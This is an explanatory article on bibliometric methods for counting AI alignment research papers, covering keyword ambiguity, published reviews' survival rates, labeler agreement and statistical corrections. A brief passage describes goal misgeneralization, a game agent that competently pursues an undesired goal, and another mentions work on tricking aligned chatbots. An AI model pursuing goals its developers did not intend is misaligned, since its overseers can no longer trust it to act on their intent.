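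Translation papers also use "source" and "target", for the two languages. Mistaking a translation paper for a domain alignment paper doesn't affect the count of AI alignment research, because both kinds are excluded.

The abstract of *An Unsupervised Tensor-Based Domain Alignment* is easy to recognize as domain alignment because it mentions "source and target tensors", an "invariant subspace" and "domain adaptation", and nothing about intentions or values. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) and *CFL* (2025), whose subtitle includes "Domain Alignment in Machine Learning", are recognizable from their titles.

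A search of titles and abstracts for "alignment" misses many papers on domain alignment, because researchers more often call the technique "domain adaptation". The abstracts by Ben-David, Ganin, Zhao, Vardi and their colleagues don't even contain the stem "align". The results therefore depend on each team's choice of words.

### A borderline paper on human preferences

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses adversarial domain alignment to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers according to what people would prefer. Developers can then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Most preference data is in English, so Wu and Choudhury wanted a reward model that also works in languages without such data.

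The model has one part that learns from English preferences and another that estimates the distance between the English text and the unlabeled text in the other language. Training makes the first part more accurate while shrinking the distance. Average accuracy at predicting preferences in Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. In another test, with 10 labeled examples from a safety dataset, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%.

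A broad count of AI alignment research should include this paper because it trains a model on human judgments of which output is better. A filter that removes every abstract containing "source domain" and "target domain" would exclude it. A strict count would probably exclude it as well, because the abstract is about predicting preferences where data is scarce and doesn't mention preventing a system from acting against anyone's intent.

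### Distributional shift as a safety problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, list robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems in preventing accidents. They imagine a cleaning robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then does damage with them in an office. They worry especially about systems that are confident but wrong, such as a medical classifier so sure of a mistaken diagnosis that nobody checks it. They want a system to perform well on new data and to detect when it is performing badly. They name transfer learning among the relevant research areas.

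Someone counting AI *safety* papers could reasonably include the hospital study for its topic rather than for the word "alignment". The abstract by Amodei and colleagues doesn't contain that word.

For AI alignment, the case is weaker. Ji and colleagues make learning under distribution shift one of four areas of alignment research, but they focus on whether a system's *objectives*, rather than its capabilities, carry over to new conditions. In one of their examples, a video game agent is supposed to collect a coin, but when researchers move the coin, the agent often ignores it and runs to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes such failures as cases where a system "competently pursues an undesired goal". The lung cancer classifier simply performs worse in a new hospital, so it doesn't count under the rule that excludes errors of competence.

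That distinction can be unclear. Ji and colleagues also give a simpler example, an image classifier that relies on green grass to recognize cows. If that counts as learning the wrong goal, so might a cancer classifier that relies on one hospital's stain. To keep the two apart, a counter could require the abstract to discuss a system's goals or its users' intentions. Judging by its topic, *You Are What You Eat* (2025) would pass, because it is about whether the effects of alignment training are more fragile than a model's capabilities when conditions change.

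In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for much closer ties between the two fields. They match particular causes of distribution shift to safety issues and show that some methods for one can serve the other. Their idea of safety is very broad. For example, they link correcting unrepresentative training data to choosing smaller training sets, which they count as a safety benefit because researchers with less computing power could then examine advanced models. Anyone counting alignment papers who accepted every link of this kind would include papers whose authors never mention safety.

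Anyone who counts work on distributional shift as AI safety research has to search for it directly, using terms such as "domain adaptation" and "distribution shift". If a collection has 100 qualifying papers on the topic and only 20 use "alignment" in their abstracts, searching abstracts for "alignment" would miss the other 80.

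## How many hits survived when published reviews checked them

The clues for each older sense help sort hits one at a time, but they don't show how many hits will be wrong. Published literature reviews offer some evidence of that. Reviewers often start with a keyword search, read the results and discard what doesn't belong. If they report how many hits they found and kept, readers can calculate the survival rate (the share kept), which is the query's precision for what the reviewers were looking for.

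Six reviews of AI alignment and neighboring topics give usable numbers, although none of the teams searched for "alignment" alone. Two cover language processing. For *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) looked for research on adapting AI systems to human preferences and values. Dönmez and Falenska used a similar procedure to survey work on sociotechnical alignment, or whether AI systems behave in socially desirable ways.

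*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* also covers machine learning and human-computer interaction, and includes research on how people adapt to AI. For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) looked for papers on getting AI systems to act in line with human values. The last two reviews are broader. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research in *AI Safety for Everyone*. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected papers on AI safety and AI ethics to see how often the two communities work together.

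| Review | Collection | Hits | Kept | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | ACL Anthology and arXiv's language category, to February 2023 | 175 | 57 | 33% |
| *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* | Leading venues in three fields, 2019 to January 2024 | 2,136 | 411 | 19% |
| Dönmez and Falenska | ACL Anthology, 2022 to August 2025 | 1,089 | 497 | 46% |
| McKinlay and colleagues, main search | Computer science papers in the Scopus index, to November 2023 | 535 | 90 | 17% |
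| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Scopus and Web of Science, to November 2023 | 2,783 | 383 | 14% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% |

The 497 papers in the table are those that Dönmez and Falenska judged to be about alignment, but they used only 281 of them, or 26% of the hits. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh include 117 papers that they found by following references, and don't say how many of those they kept. Between 10% (if they kept all 117) and 14% (if they kept none) of their database hits survived.

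The share of hits that survived varies too much between reviews to use a typical figure in a new count. Knowing what each team searched for and excluded helps in interpreting its rate.

### What they searched for

Kirk and colleagues listed words and stems, including "align", "human", "value", "moral", "feedback" and "harm", and selected titles that contained at least two of them. After checking a sample of 100 papers, they decided that a minimum of two was the best compromise between relevance and the number of papers to read.

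Requiring a second keyword doesn't guarantee relevance. Among the ten titles compared earlier, this rule would match *MoLingo* and the brain-scan paper but miss both papers on AI alignment.

Stems caused trouble too. Cutting "value" to "valu" brought in titles with the word "evaluation", so the team left "value" whole.

Dönmez and Falenska searched for abstracts containing at least two of "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". They dropped "norm" because it produced too many irrelevant matches. They ended up with 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment, but "sociotech" appears in only 4 abstracts, so researchers who work on a topic don't necessarily use the reviewer's name for it.

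Their keyword counts also give a rough idea of how precise a search for "align" alone would be. The stem appears in 3,344 abstracts, about three times as many as the two-keyword query returned. If all 497 alignment papers contain it, they make up 15% of those abstracts. The true precision could be higher, because nobody checked abstracts that contain "align" but none of the other keywords, or lower, because some of the 497 may have matched on other words instead, such as "feedback" and "prefer".

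McKinlay and colleagues used phrases instead. Their main search required "value align\*", "alignment problem\*", "value-based reasoning" or "human preference\*", where the asterisk allows any ending, along with a term for AI or autonomous systems. Biologists and database researchers also use "alignment problem", for aligning sequences and entities respectively. The team knew from an earlier trial review which irrelevant topics to expect, so they excluded papers that mentioned "protein sequence\*", "genome\*", "knowledge-graph", "time-series" or "SINS". SINS is presumably a type of inertial navigation system, which has to work out its orientation before use, a step engineers call alignment.

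The search excluded some of the older senses of "alignment" before the hits were counted, so the 17% survival rate would probably have been lower without the exclusions.

Roytburg and Miller used a keyword list that doesn't contain "alignment" on its own. The closest terms among its 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords are "AI alignment research", "goal misalignment" and "value misalignment". A paper had to match only one keyword, and the list includes words as common as "testing", "validation" and "transparency". Their survival rate shows how noisy a long list of general keywords can be, but it isn't evidence about the word "alignment".

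Two of the published queries seem incomplete. According to *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a paper needed at least one keyword in its title or abstract, and the keywords included "model", "user" and "algorithm". Only 2,136 of 34,213 papers (6%) passed. "Model" alone should match far more than 6% of papers from machine learning conferences, so the team must have required some combination of keywords that they don't describe.

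Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with a term for AI or machine learning, one of "safe\*", "robust\*" and "align\*", and a term for building or running a system, such as "model\*" or "data\*". Two large databases should contain many more than 2,666 such papers. Repeating either search from the printed keywords would probably produce a very different number of hits, and therefore a different survival rate.

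### Older senses that reviewers excluded by name

The exclusion rules confirm that older senses of "alignment" turn up in real searches. Kirk and colleagues excluded papers that align parts of a language model in a purely functional way, such as word embedding alignment and sequence alignment. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* excluded entity, cross-lingual, cross-domain and multi-modal alignment. Together, the two lists cover most of the older senses.

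McKinlay and colleagues found two more sources of confusion. In robotics, "alignment" can refer to people and machines coordinating their physical movements, so the team excluded papers that used it only in that way. Many computer science papers also use "value" for a measurement or the output of a function, so a paper can contain "value alignment" without being about moral values.

Excluding papers by phrase, without checking what they are about, can also remove relevant ones. One team lists "cross-lingual alignment" as an exclusion, but Dönmez and Falenska's final set includes a group of 21 papers they label "Multilingual instruction tuning and cross-lingual alignment". Some of those papers study whether safety training works in other languages, which is clearly AI alignment research.

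Some papers that use "alignment" in an older sense also survive. Kirk and colleagues kept one on "vocabulary alignment", in which a dialogue system scores well for using the same words as the person it is talking to. They had a reason to include it, since people may prefer such a system.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept enough papers on domain adaptation for it to stand out as a theme, and one of their examples of influential safety research is about domain-adversarial training. Including such work is reasonable in a review of AI safety, but counting all 383 papers as AI alignment research would mean counting domain alignment too.

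### Papers that reviewers dropped for other reasons

Reviews can also reject hits that are about AI alignment, so subtracting the survival rate from 100% doesn't give the share of hits that use an older sense. Suppose two teams each keep 33 of 100 hits. The first rejects 60 papers on translation and 7 opinion pieces about AI alignment, while the second rejects 7 and 60 respectively. Their survival rates are the same, but 40 of the first team's hits were about AI alignment, compared with 93 of the second team's.

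Real reviews mix these reasons. Kirk and colleagues included a paper only if it was about aligning AI with human preferences or values, used language as its main medium, and contained empirical work. They would have rejected an essay on AI alignment because it had no empirical work, and a study that tuned an image generator on human preferences because its main medium wasn't language. The 118 papers they rejected include an unknown number of each kind, along with papers that used "alignment" in an older sense.

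*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* has much stricter rules. It excludes work on computer vision, speech, games, physical robots, art and emotion, as well as studies in which people don't interact with AI. It also excludes language processing papers on particular tasks, including translation, hate speech detection, and "adversarial and defense". That last category seems to cover the paper by Carlini and colleagues on tricking aligned chatbots, which belongs in even a strict count of AI alignment research.

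McKinlay and colleagues screened the 535 hits by title and abstract and kept 162, or 30%. This step presumably removed most of the papers on unrelated subjects. They then checked the full texts and kept the 90 papers that discussed the challenge of getting people and AI systems to act in aligned ways and also defined value alignment in some form. Some of the 72 papers excluded at this stage may have been about AI alignment without defining it, and the team couldn't get access to others.

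The same team ran two smaller searches. One, on virtue ethics and the social contract, returned 138 papers, and they kept 31. The other, on multi-agent systems, returned 53 and added only 8, partly because the earlier searches had already found some of the rest, so 8 out of 53 doesn't measure the search's precision. The three searches add up to 726 hits, but the review lists a total of 734.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept a paper only if it focused on AI, presented a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offered something beyond one narrow application. Their search terms included "robust\*", so many of the papers they rejected were probably about making a model more accurate on noisy data. The low survival rate may be due more to "robust" than to "align".

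A survival rate also leaves out the papers that a search missed. Kirk and colleagues checked 72 more papers cited by those they had kept and added 38, bringing the total to 95. Their query had found only 60% of these, partly because some of the added papers came from outside the two collections they searched. McKinlay and colleagues did the same and added 44 of 75 papers. Both reviews kept more than half of the papers they found through references, but a third or less of those they found by keyword. This comparison is tilted toward references, because a relevant paper had already cited each of those candidates.

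### One keyword list, very different conferences

Roytburg and Miller used a language model to decide which hits to keep. They give results for each conference or archive, so readers can see how much the survival rate depends on the collection.

| Source | Papers | Hits | Kept | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 97% |
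| FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| AIES (AI ethics and society) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| AAAI (general AI) | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| ACL Anthology (language processing) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |

The hits in these rows add up to 11,746, not the printed 11,831, but the difference barely affects the overall survival rate. The choice of venues affects it much more. At the three conferences that specialize in safety or ethics, 96% of hits survived, compared with 49% at the rest.

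Language processing papers were probably rejected so often because of the ethics keywords. The list includes "hate speech", "misinformation" and "stereotyping", and many researchers build systems to detect these. The language model had instructions to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field's problems, so a paper on hate speech detection could easily match a keyword and then be rejected.

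The difference between ICLR and NeurIPS is harder to explain. Both are large machine learning conferences that publish similar work, yet the keywords matched 6% of papers at ICLR and 13% at NeurIPS, and 98% of the ICLR matches survived compared with 53% of the NeurIPS matches. A difference that large may come from how the team collected or matched the records. Applying the precision measured at ICLR to NeurIPS would overestimate the number of relevant NeurIPS papers by 86%.

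Roytburg and Miller also tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labeled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The false-positive rate is the share of papers outside the target topic that match anyway, not the share of hits that are wrong.

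The 41% false positive rate can't hold for the whole collection. After filtering, about 96,000 of the 102,329 papers fell outside safety and ethics. If the safety keywords had matched 41% of those, they would have produced more than 39,000 false positives. But the safety and ethics keywords together matched fewer than 12,000 papers, about 12% of the collection, and that includes the correct matches. The test of the safety keywords may have produced a higher rate because it also counted the 75 ethics papers as negatives, and ethics papers often use safety terms.

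If the language model's decisions were right, the keywords wrongly matched less than 6% of the papers outside the target. Nearly half of the hits were still wrong, because papers outside the target outnumbered those inside it by about 15 to 1. The same problem arises when counting AI alignment papers in a general collection, where a keyword that wrongly matches only a small share of the other papers can still return a list made up largely of wrong hits.

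### What one review's clusters contained

None of the six teams reports how many of its rejected papers used "alignment" in an older sense. Dönmez and Falenska come closest, because they sorted their hits into topics before reading them.

The team started with 37,260 entries from the ACL Anthology. Removing those without an English abstract left 34,135, and 1,089 of these matched at least two keywords. A topic model, which groups texts that use similar language, sorted the hits into clusters. The team removed ten clusters that were clearly about something else, and they read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers.

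According to their appendix, this step removed 373 papers, but that would leave 716 of the 1,089 hits, not 790. The 373 is almost certainly a mistake, because the ten removed clusters contain only 298 papers in the cluster table. The whole table contains 1,088 papers, one fewer than the number of hits, and removing 298 leaves 790.

| Removed cluster | Papers |
|---|---|
| Vision-language and multimodal alignment | 69 |
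| Reasoning and self-improvement | 38 |
| Machine translation and multilingual generation | 33 |
| Agents and sequential decisions | 27 |
| Recommender systems and user preferences | 27 |
| Evaluating and controlling generated text | 24 |
| Medical uses | 22 |
| Summarization | 22 |
| Education and feedback for learning | 22 |
| Code generation | 14 |

Only two of these clusters are obvious places to find older senses of "alignment": vision-language work (cross-modal alignment) and machine translation (word alignment). Together they contain 102 papers, or 9% of the hits. Other keywords also seem to have caused confusion. In education research, "feedback" often means comments on a student's work, and in recommender-system research, "preferences" are what customers like to watch or buy.

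The 9% doesn't measure the share of papers that use older senses of "alignment", and it could be higher or lower than that share. Any two keywords were enough for a match, so papers in the two clusters didn't have to contain "align". Some may also have been about preference tuning. The borderline translation study by Wu, Nagata and colleagues has both "alignment" and "preference" in its title, so it is the kind of paper that would match this query, be placed in the translation cluster and be removed before anyone read it.

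However, the team rejected another 293 papers after reading their titles and abstracts, and some of those may have used "alignment" in an older sense. The query had probably already excluded many more such papers, because a paper on word alignment is unlikely to mention morals, preferences or feedback. A search for "alignment" alone would return a larger share of papers that use the older senses.

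The reading stage also depended on judgment, and even trained readers with written rules can disagree about what counts as alignment. Three master's students in computational linguistics decided which papers were about alignment, after practicing on 100 of them in two rounds. Dönmez and Falenska measured the students' agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.55 in the first round and 0.80 in the second, after the students had discussed their disagreements. Before Kirk and colleagues refined their criteria, two of them agreed on 82% of 70 test papers.

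The students also accepted 216 papers that didn't make the final set, 206 because they were purely technical and 10 because they involved images or other media. Anyone who used the final 281 as a count of AI alignment papers would miss these 216.

Dönmez and Falenska have published the code they used to build their collection. Someone could rerun it, read the roughly 590 rejected hits and record what "alignment" means in each, if the word appears at all. That would show how many of this query's errors come from older senses of the word. To measure the share of those senses in a search for the bare word, someone would have to label a sample of the 3,344 abstracts that contain "align".

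## Estimating and correcting the miscount from a labeled sample

Anyone who labels a few hundred papers can turn a keyword total into a fair estimate of the number of target papers. Most of the methods in this section come from epidemiologists, who have the same problem when they search medical records for a disease. Some of the records they find belong to people who don't have the disease, and the search misses some people who do.

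1. Write down the definition of a target paper.
2. Run the query, remove duplicates, and group the hits by year and venue.
3. Draw a random sample of hits from each group. The first 200 results won't do, because search engines often sort by relevance, so the top of the list may hold more target papers than the rest.
4. Have two people label each sampled paper separately. They accept or reject it, record the sense of "alignment" it uses, and add a "borderline" mark if the definition doesn't clearly settle the matter.
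5. Measure how well the two agree, then have them discuss their disagreements and settle on one label for each paper.
6. Calculate the precision for each group.
7. Estimate recall from a list of target papers that someone gathered without using the query.
8. Calculate the corrected count:

hits × precision / recall.

Multiplying by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds the target papers that the query missed.

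### Measuring agreement between the labelers

Two labelers will agree on some papers by luck. If each rejected 90% of papers at random, they would still give the same label to 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the labelers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

To find *p*ₑ, multiply the shares that the two labelers accept, multiply the shares that they reject, and add the two products. Here is an invented sample of 200 hits:

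| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| A rejects | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The labelers agree on 175 papers, or 87.5%. Chance agreement is 0.475 × 0.45 + 0.525 × 0.55, or about 0.50, so kappa is 0.75. That is slightly below the 0.80 that Dönmez and Falenska's students eventually reached.

Kappa is easy to confuse with plain agreement. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for two annotators who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. They give 111 examples alongside it, and 111/120 is exactly 0.925, so the reported figure is almost certainly plain agreement. If each annotator accepted about half of the papers, the real kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

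When target papers are rare, plain agreement can be high even though the labelers disagree about most of the papers that either of them accepts. Suppose each labeler accepts 10 of 200 hits, but they have only 4 of those papers in common. They agree on 94% of the sample, yet kappa is only 0.37. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a simpler check for this situation, the proportion of positive agreement. It divides the number of papers that both labelers accept by the average number that each accepts, which gives 4 out of 10, or 40%.

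A good kappa doesn't rule out a consistent difference in strictness either. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians read the same 20 fetal heart recordings and agree on 17, for a kappa of 0.69. The same doctor sees a problem in all three disagreements, so that doctor reports 9 abnormal recordings and the other reports 6. If two people labeling papers differed in the same way, one's corrected count would be 50% higher than the other's. Comparing how many papers each labeler accepts would reveal this.

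### Estimating precision

Suppose the two labelers settle their 25 disagreements and end up with 90 target papers. The estimated precision is 90 out of 200, or 45%, but another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* is the sample size, its ends are

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

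where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the range is about 38% to 52%. A sample of 50 with the same share would give roughly 32% to 59%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many papers.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which can be badly wrong when the share is small. If a sample of 50 contains no target papers, this interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying certainty that there are none, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%. *Confidence intervals*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, points out another advantage of the Wilson interval, which is that its lower limit can never be negative.

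A bigger sample doesn't reliably make the simpler interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true share is 0.5%, the supposed 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. They recommend the Wilson interval or a similar one for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, the Wilson interval and the two alternatives they favor give very similar results.

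### Estimating recall

Recall can't be estimated from the labeled hits, but medical librarians estimate it by counting how many papers already known to be relevant a search returns. In *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) used this method to test how well standard searches find randomized trials in MEDLINE, a large medical index. They took the trials included in 105 published reviews and counted how many each search returned. The broadest search found 1,422 of the 1,456 trials that were in MEDLINE, or 98%, and the narrowest found 91%.

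Sampson and colleagues conclude that a list of about 100 known items is enough for this kind of test. Their trials came from many reviews, which limits the effect of a poor search in any one review.

The list should include only papers that are in the collection. The 105 reviews included 2,014 trials in all, and counting those missing from MEDLINE as failures would have lowered the broadest search's score from 98% to about 70%. The lower figure is a fair measure of how much of the literature a MEDLINE search covers, but the search terms did not cause the drop.

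The method overstates recall if the reviews missed papers, and this risk is especially high for a count of "alignment" papers. Dönmez and Falenska found their 497 alignment papers with a query that included the stem "align". Papers that avoid the word were less likely to get onto their list, so testing a search for "alignment" against it would overstate the search's recall. Better sources include reading lists and the papers that reviewers added by following references. The LessWrong team's safety papers would also be a good starting point, since the team didn't select them by keyword. Whatever the source, whoever is counting has to apply the written definition to each paper before adding it to the list.

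Another option is to sample papers that the query did *not* return, but this is difficult when target papers are rare. If 300 of 48,000 unreturned papers are target papers, a random sample of 200 would contain about one. Kegler (2005), in *Reporting incidence from a surveillance system with an operational case definition*, gives the same warning about uncommon medical conditions.

Narrowing the pool first makes this more practical. *Positive predictive value of a case definition for diabetes mellitus* estimated how many young patients its definition had missed by checking records that involved diabetes in some way but didn't meet the definition. Someone counting alignment papers could likewise sample papers that lack "alignment" but mention "human intent", "human preferences" or "reward hacking". This would still miss target papers that contain none of those terms, so the recall estimate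 would again be too high.

### The corrected count

Suppose that the invented query returned 2,000 hits, all from one venue and one year. The labelers' sample puts precision at 45%, and 75 of 100 known target papers contain the search term, so recall is 75%. The corrected count is

2,000 × 0.45 / 0.75 = 1,200.

The raw count is therefore 1.67 times the true count. Of the 2,000 hits, 1,100 are false positives, but the query also missed 300 target papers, so the total is only 800 too high. Removing only the false positives would give 900 papers, which is 25% too low. The two kinds of error cancel when precision equals recall.

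Both percentages are estimates, and the uncertainty in the corrected count has to reflect that. If *p* comes from *n* labeled hits and *r* from *m* known papers, the relative standard error of the corrected count is approximately

√[ (1 − *p*)/(*np*) + (1 − *r*)/(*mr*) ].

With 200 hits and 100 known papers, this is about 9.7%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 990 to 1,450. The interval is slightly lopsided because its ends come from dividing and multiplying 1,200 by the same factor. Readers can also get an interval by simulation, redrawing both samples with replacement thousands of times, recalculating the count each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

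A corrected count's confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the precision estimate. Kegler simulated what happens when it is left out, using health records. When researchers checked only 10% of the cases they had found, the same share as in the invented alignment count, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 68% to 86% of the time. Including the uncertainty in precision raised this to between 92% and 95%.

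Borderline papers can matter as much as sampling error. Suppose the labelers marked 20 of the 200 papers as borderline. Reclassifying all 20 would raise the number of target papers from 90 to 110 if the labelers had rejected them, or lower it to 70 if they had accepted them.

| Treatment of the 20 borderline papers | Target papers in the sample | Precision | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first labeled | 90 | 45% | 1,200 |
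| Moved in | 110 | 55% | 1,467 |
| Moved out | 70 | 35% | 933 |

Changing the label on a tenth of the sample moves the total up or down by 267 papers. The resulting range, 933 to 1,467, is wider than the 95% interval for sampling error. Narrowing it requires a clearer definition rather than more labeled papers. Anyone who can't settle on a definition should publish both totals.

The table keeps recall at 75%, which isn't quite right, because the list of known target papers should follow the same definition. If including borderline papers added 20 papers to that list, and 18 of them contained "alignment", recall would be 93 out of 120, or 77.5%. The higher total would be about 1,420 instead of 1,467.

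### Growth

Papers that use "alignment" in older senses can make growth in target papers look too slow, and correcting every year with the same precision figure doesn't help. Suppose these papers rise from 500 to 1,000 between two years while target papers rise from 20 to 600, and the query finds every target paper.

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older-sense papers | 500 | 1,000 | 2 times |
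| Target papers | 20 | 600 | 30 times |
| Hits | 520 | 1,600 | 3.1 times |
| Corrected with one pooled precision | 152 | 468 | 3.1 times |
| Corrected with each year's own precision | 20 | 600 | 30 times |

The two years together have 620 target papers among 2,120 hits, a pooled precision of 29%. Multiplying each year's hits by 29% gives the right total for the period but leaves the growth rate unchanged, because it scales both years by the same factor. The actual precision is 3.8% in the first year and 37.5% in the second, so the pooled estimate is more than seven times too high for the first year and 22% too low for the second. A counter therefore has to estimate precision separately for each year.

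Scholtus and van Delden (2020), in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, give a general formula for this distortion. They work at Statistics Netherlands, where one application was estimating how many police reports involve cybercrime. In terms of a paper count, let *T* be the number of target papers in the collection, *O* the number of other papers, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of other papers that match the query. The expected growth in hits is

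(*rT*₂ + *fO*₂) / (*rT*₁ + *fO*₁).

This is a weighted average of the growth in target papers and the growth in other papers. The weight on the target papers is the query's precision in the *first* year. In the invented example, the average is about 0.04 × 30 + 0.96 × 2, or 3.1. A query that starts with 4% precision therefore mostly measures the growth of research on translation, image captions and mismatched datasets.

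The hit count can also overstate the growth in target papers. If first-year precision were 50%, and target papers grew by a factor of 1.5 while older-sense papers grew by a factor of 4, hits would grow by a factor of 2.75.

Low recall doesn't distort the growth estimate if it stays constant and there are no false positives, because *r* then cancels out of the formula. But recall has probably changed for "alignment", because AI safety researchers adopted the term gradually. If 40% of target papers used it in one year and 80% in a later one, the number of target papers among the hits would double even if the field hadn't grown. The list of known papers therefore needs enough entries from each year to check whether recall changed.

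Early years are the hardest to correct. A random sample of 100 of the 520 first-year hits might contain 4 target papers, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.6% to 9.8%, or 8 to 51 target papers among all 520 hits. Even if the second year's figure were exact, growth could be anywhere from 12-fold to 74-fold. With so few hits, it makes more sense to read all 520.

### Venues and countries

Comparisons between countries go wrong for the same reason. Suppose countries A and B each publish 300 papers on AI alignment. Country A also has a large translation and computer vision community, which publishes 900 papers that use "alignment" in an older sense, while Country B publishes only 100 such papers. A keyword search returns 1,200 papers for A and 400 for B, so A appears to do three times as much AI alignment research. Multiplying both counts by the pooled precision of 37.5% gives 450 and 150, which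 leaves the ratio unchanged. Correcting it requires a separate precision for each country, 25% for A and 75% for B, which gives 300 papers each.

Something similar would happen with Roytburg and Miller's data on safety and ethics papers. Their keywords returned about 10 times as many papers from the ACL Anthology as from ICLR, but the ratio fell to 3.6 after the language model filtered the results. Multiplying both counts by the overall share of papers kept would have left the ratio at about 10.

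A query will have lower precision where target papers are rarer, even if it wrongly matches the same share of irrelevant papers everywhere. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* describes the same effect for diseases.

Splitting the hits by year, venue and country quickly produces too many groups for two people to label. Ten years and ten venues make 100 groups, and sampling 200 papers from each would mean labeling 20,000 papers. Someone who needs only the overall total can take a smaller sample from each group, correct each group separately, and add the results. The estimates for single groups will be imprecise, but their errors will partly average out in the sum. Someone who wants to compare particular years or countries should take most of the sample from those.

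### Correcting a classifier's count

A trained classifier or a language model can replace the keyword query by labeling every paper in a collection, but it still makes errors. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. The correction uses the classifier's sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of target papers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of other papers it rejects.

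If π is the true share of target papers in the collection, the share that the classifier accepts, *q*, has two parts:

*q* = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

π = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Machine learning researchers use the same kind of correction under the name "Adjusted Count", according to *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023).

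*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model's labels. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to label pairs of items from peer reviews as similar or not, and tested it on 164 pairs. It labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others correctly, so its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. With these values, the formula becomes (*q* − 0.032) / 0.840.

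Suppose a classifier with those error rates accepts 1,200 of 10,000 papers, or 12%. The estimated share of target papers is (0.12 − 0.032) / 0.840, or about 10.5%. That is roughly 1,050 papers, about 150 fewer than the classifier accepted.

In another collection of the same size, the classifier accepts only 300 papers, or 3%, and the estimate is −0.2%, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) states that the estimate is negative whenever the share accepted is lower than the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. This could easily happen when counting AI alignment papers, because they are a small part of most general collections.

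A corrected estimate above zero can also be unreliable. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. The correction uses a specificity estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been about −1%. The standard error of the 2.4% estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

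Classifying more people or papers doesn't solve this problem. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) discusses a Spanish survey in which about 5% of 61,075 people tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test's sensitivity was about 82%, and its specificity was between 96.5% and 100%. The lower specificity implies that about 1.9% of people had antibodies, and the higher one implies about 6.1%. This uncertainty came from the much smaller studies that had measured the test's accuracy.

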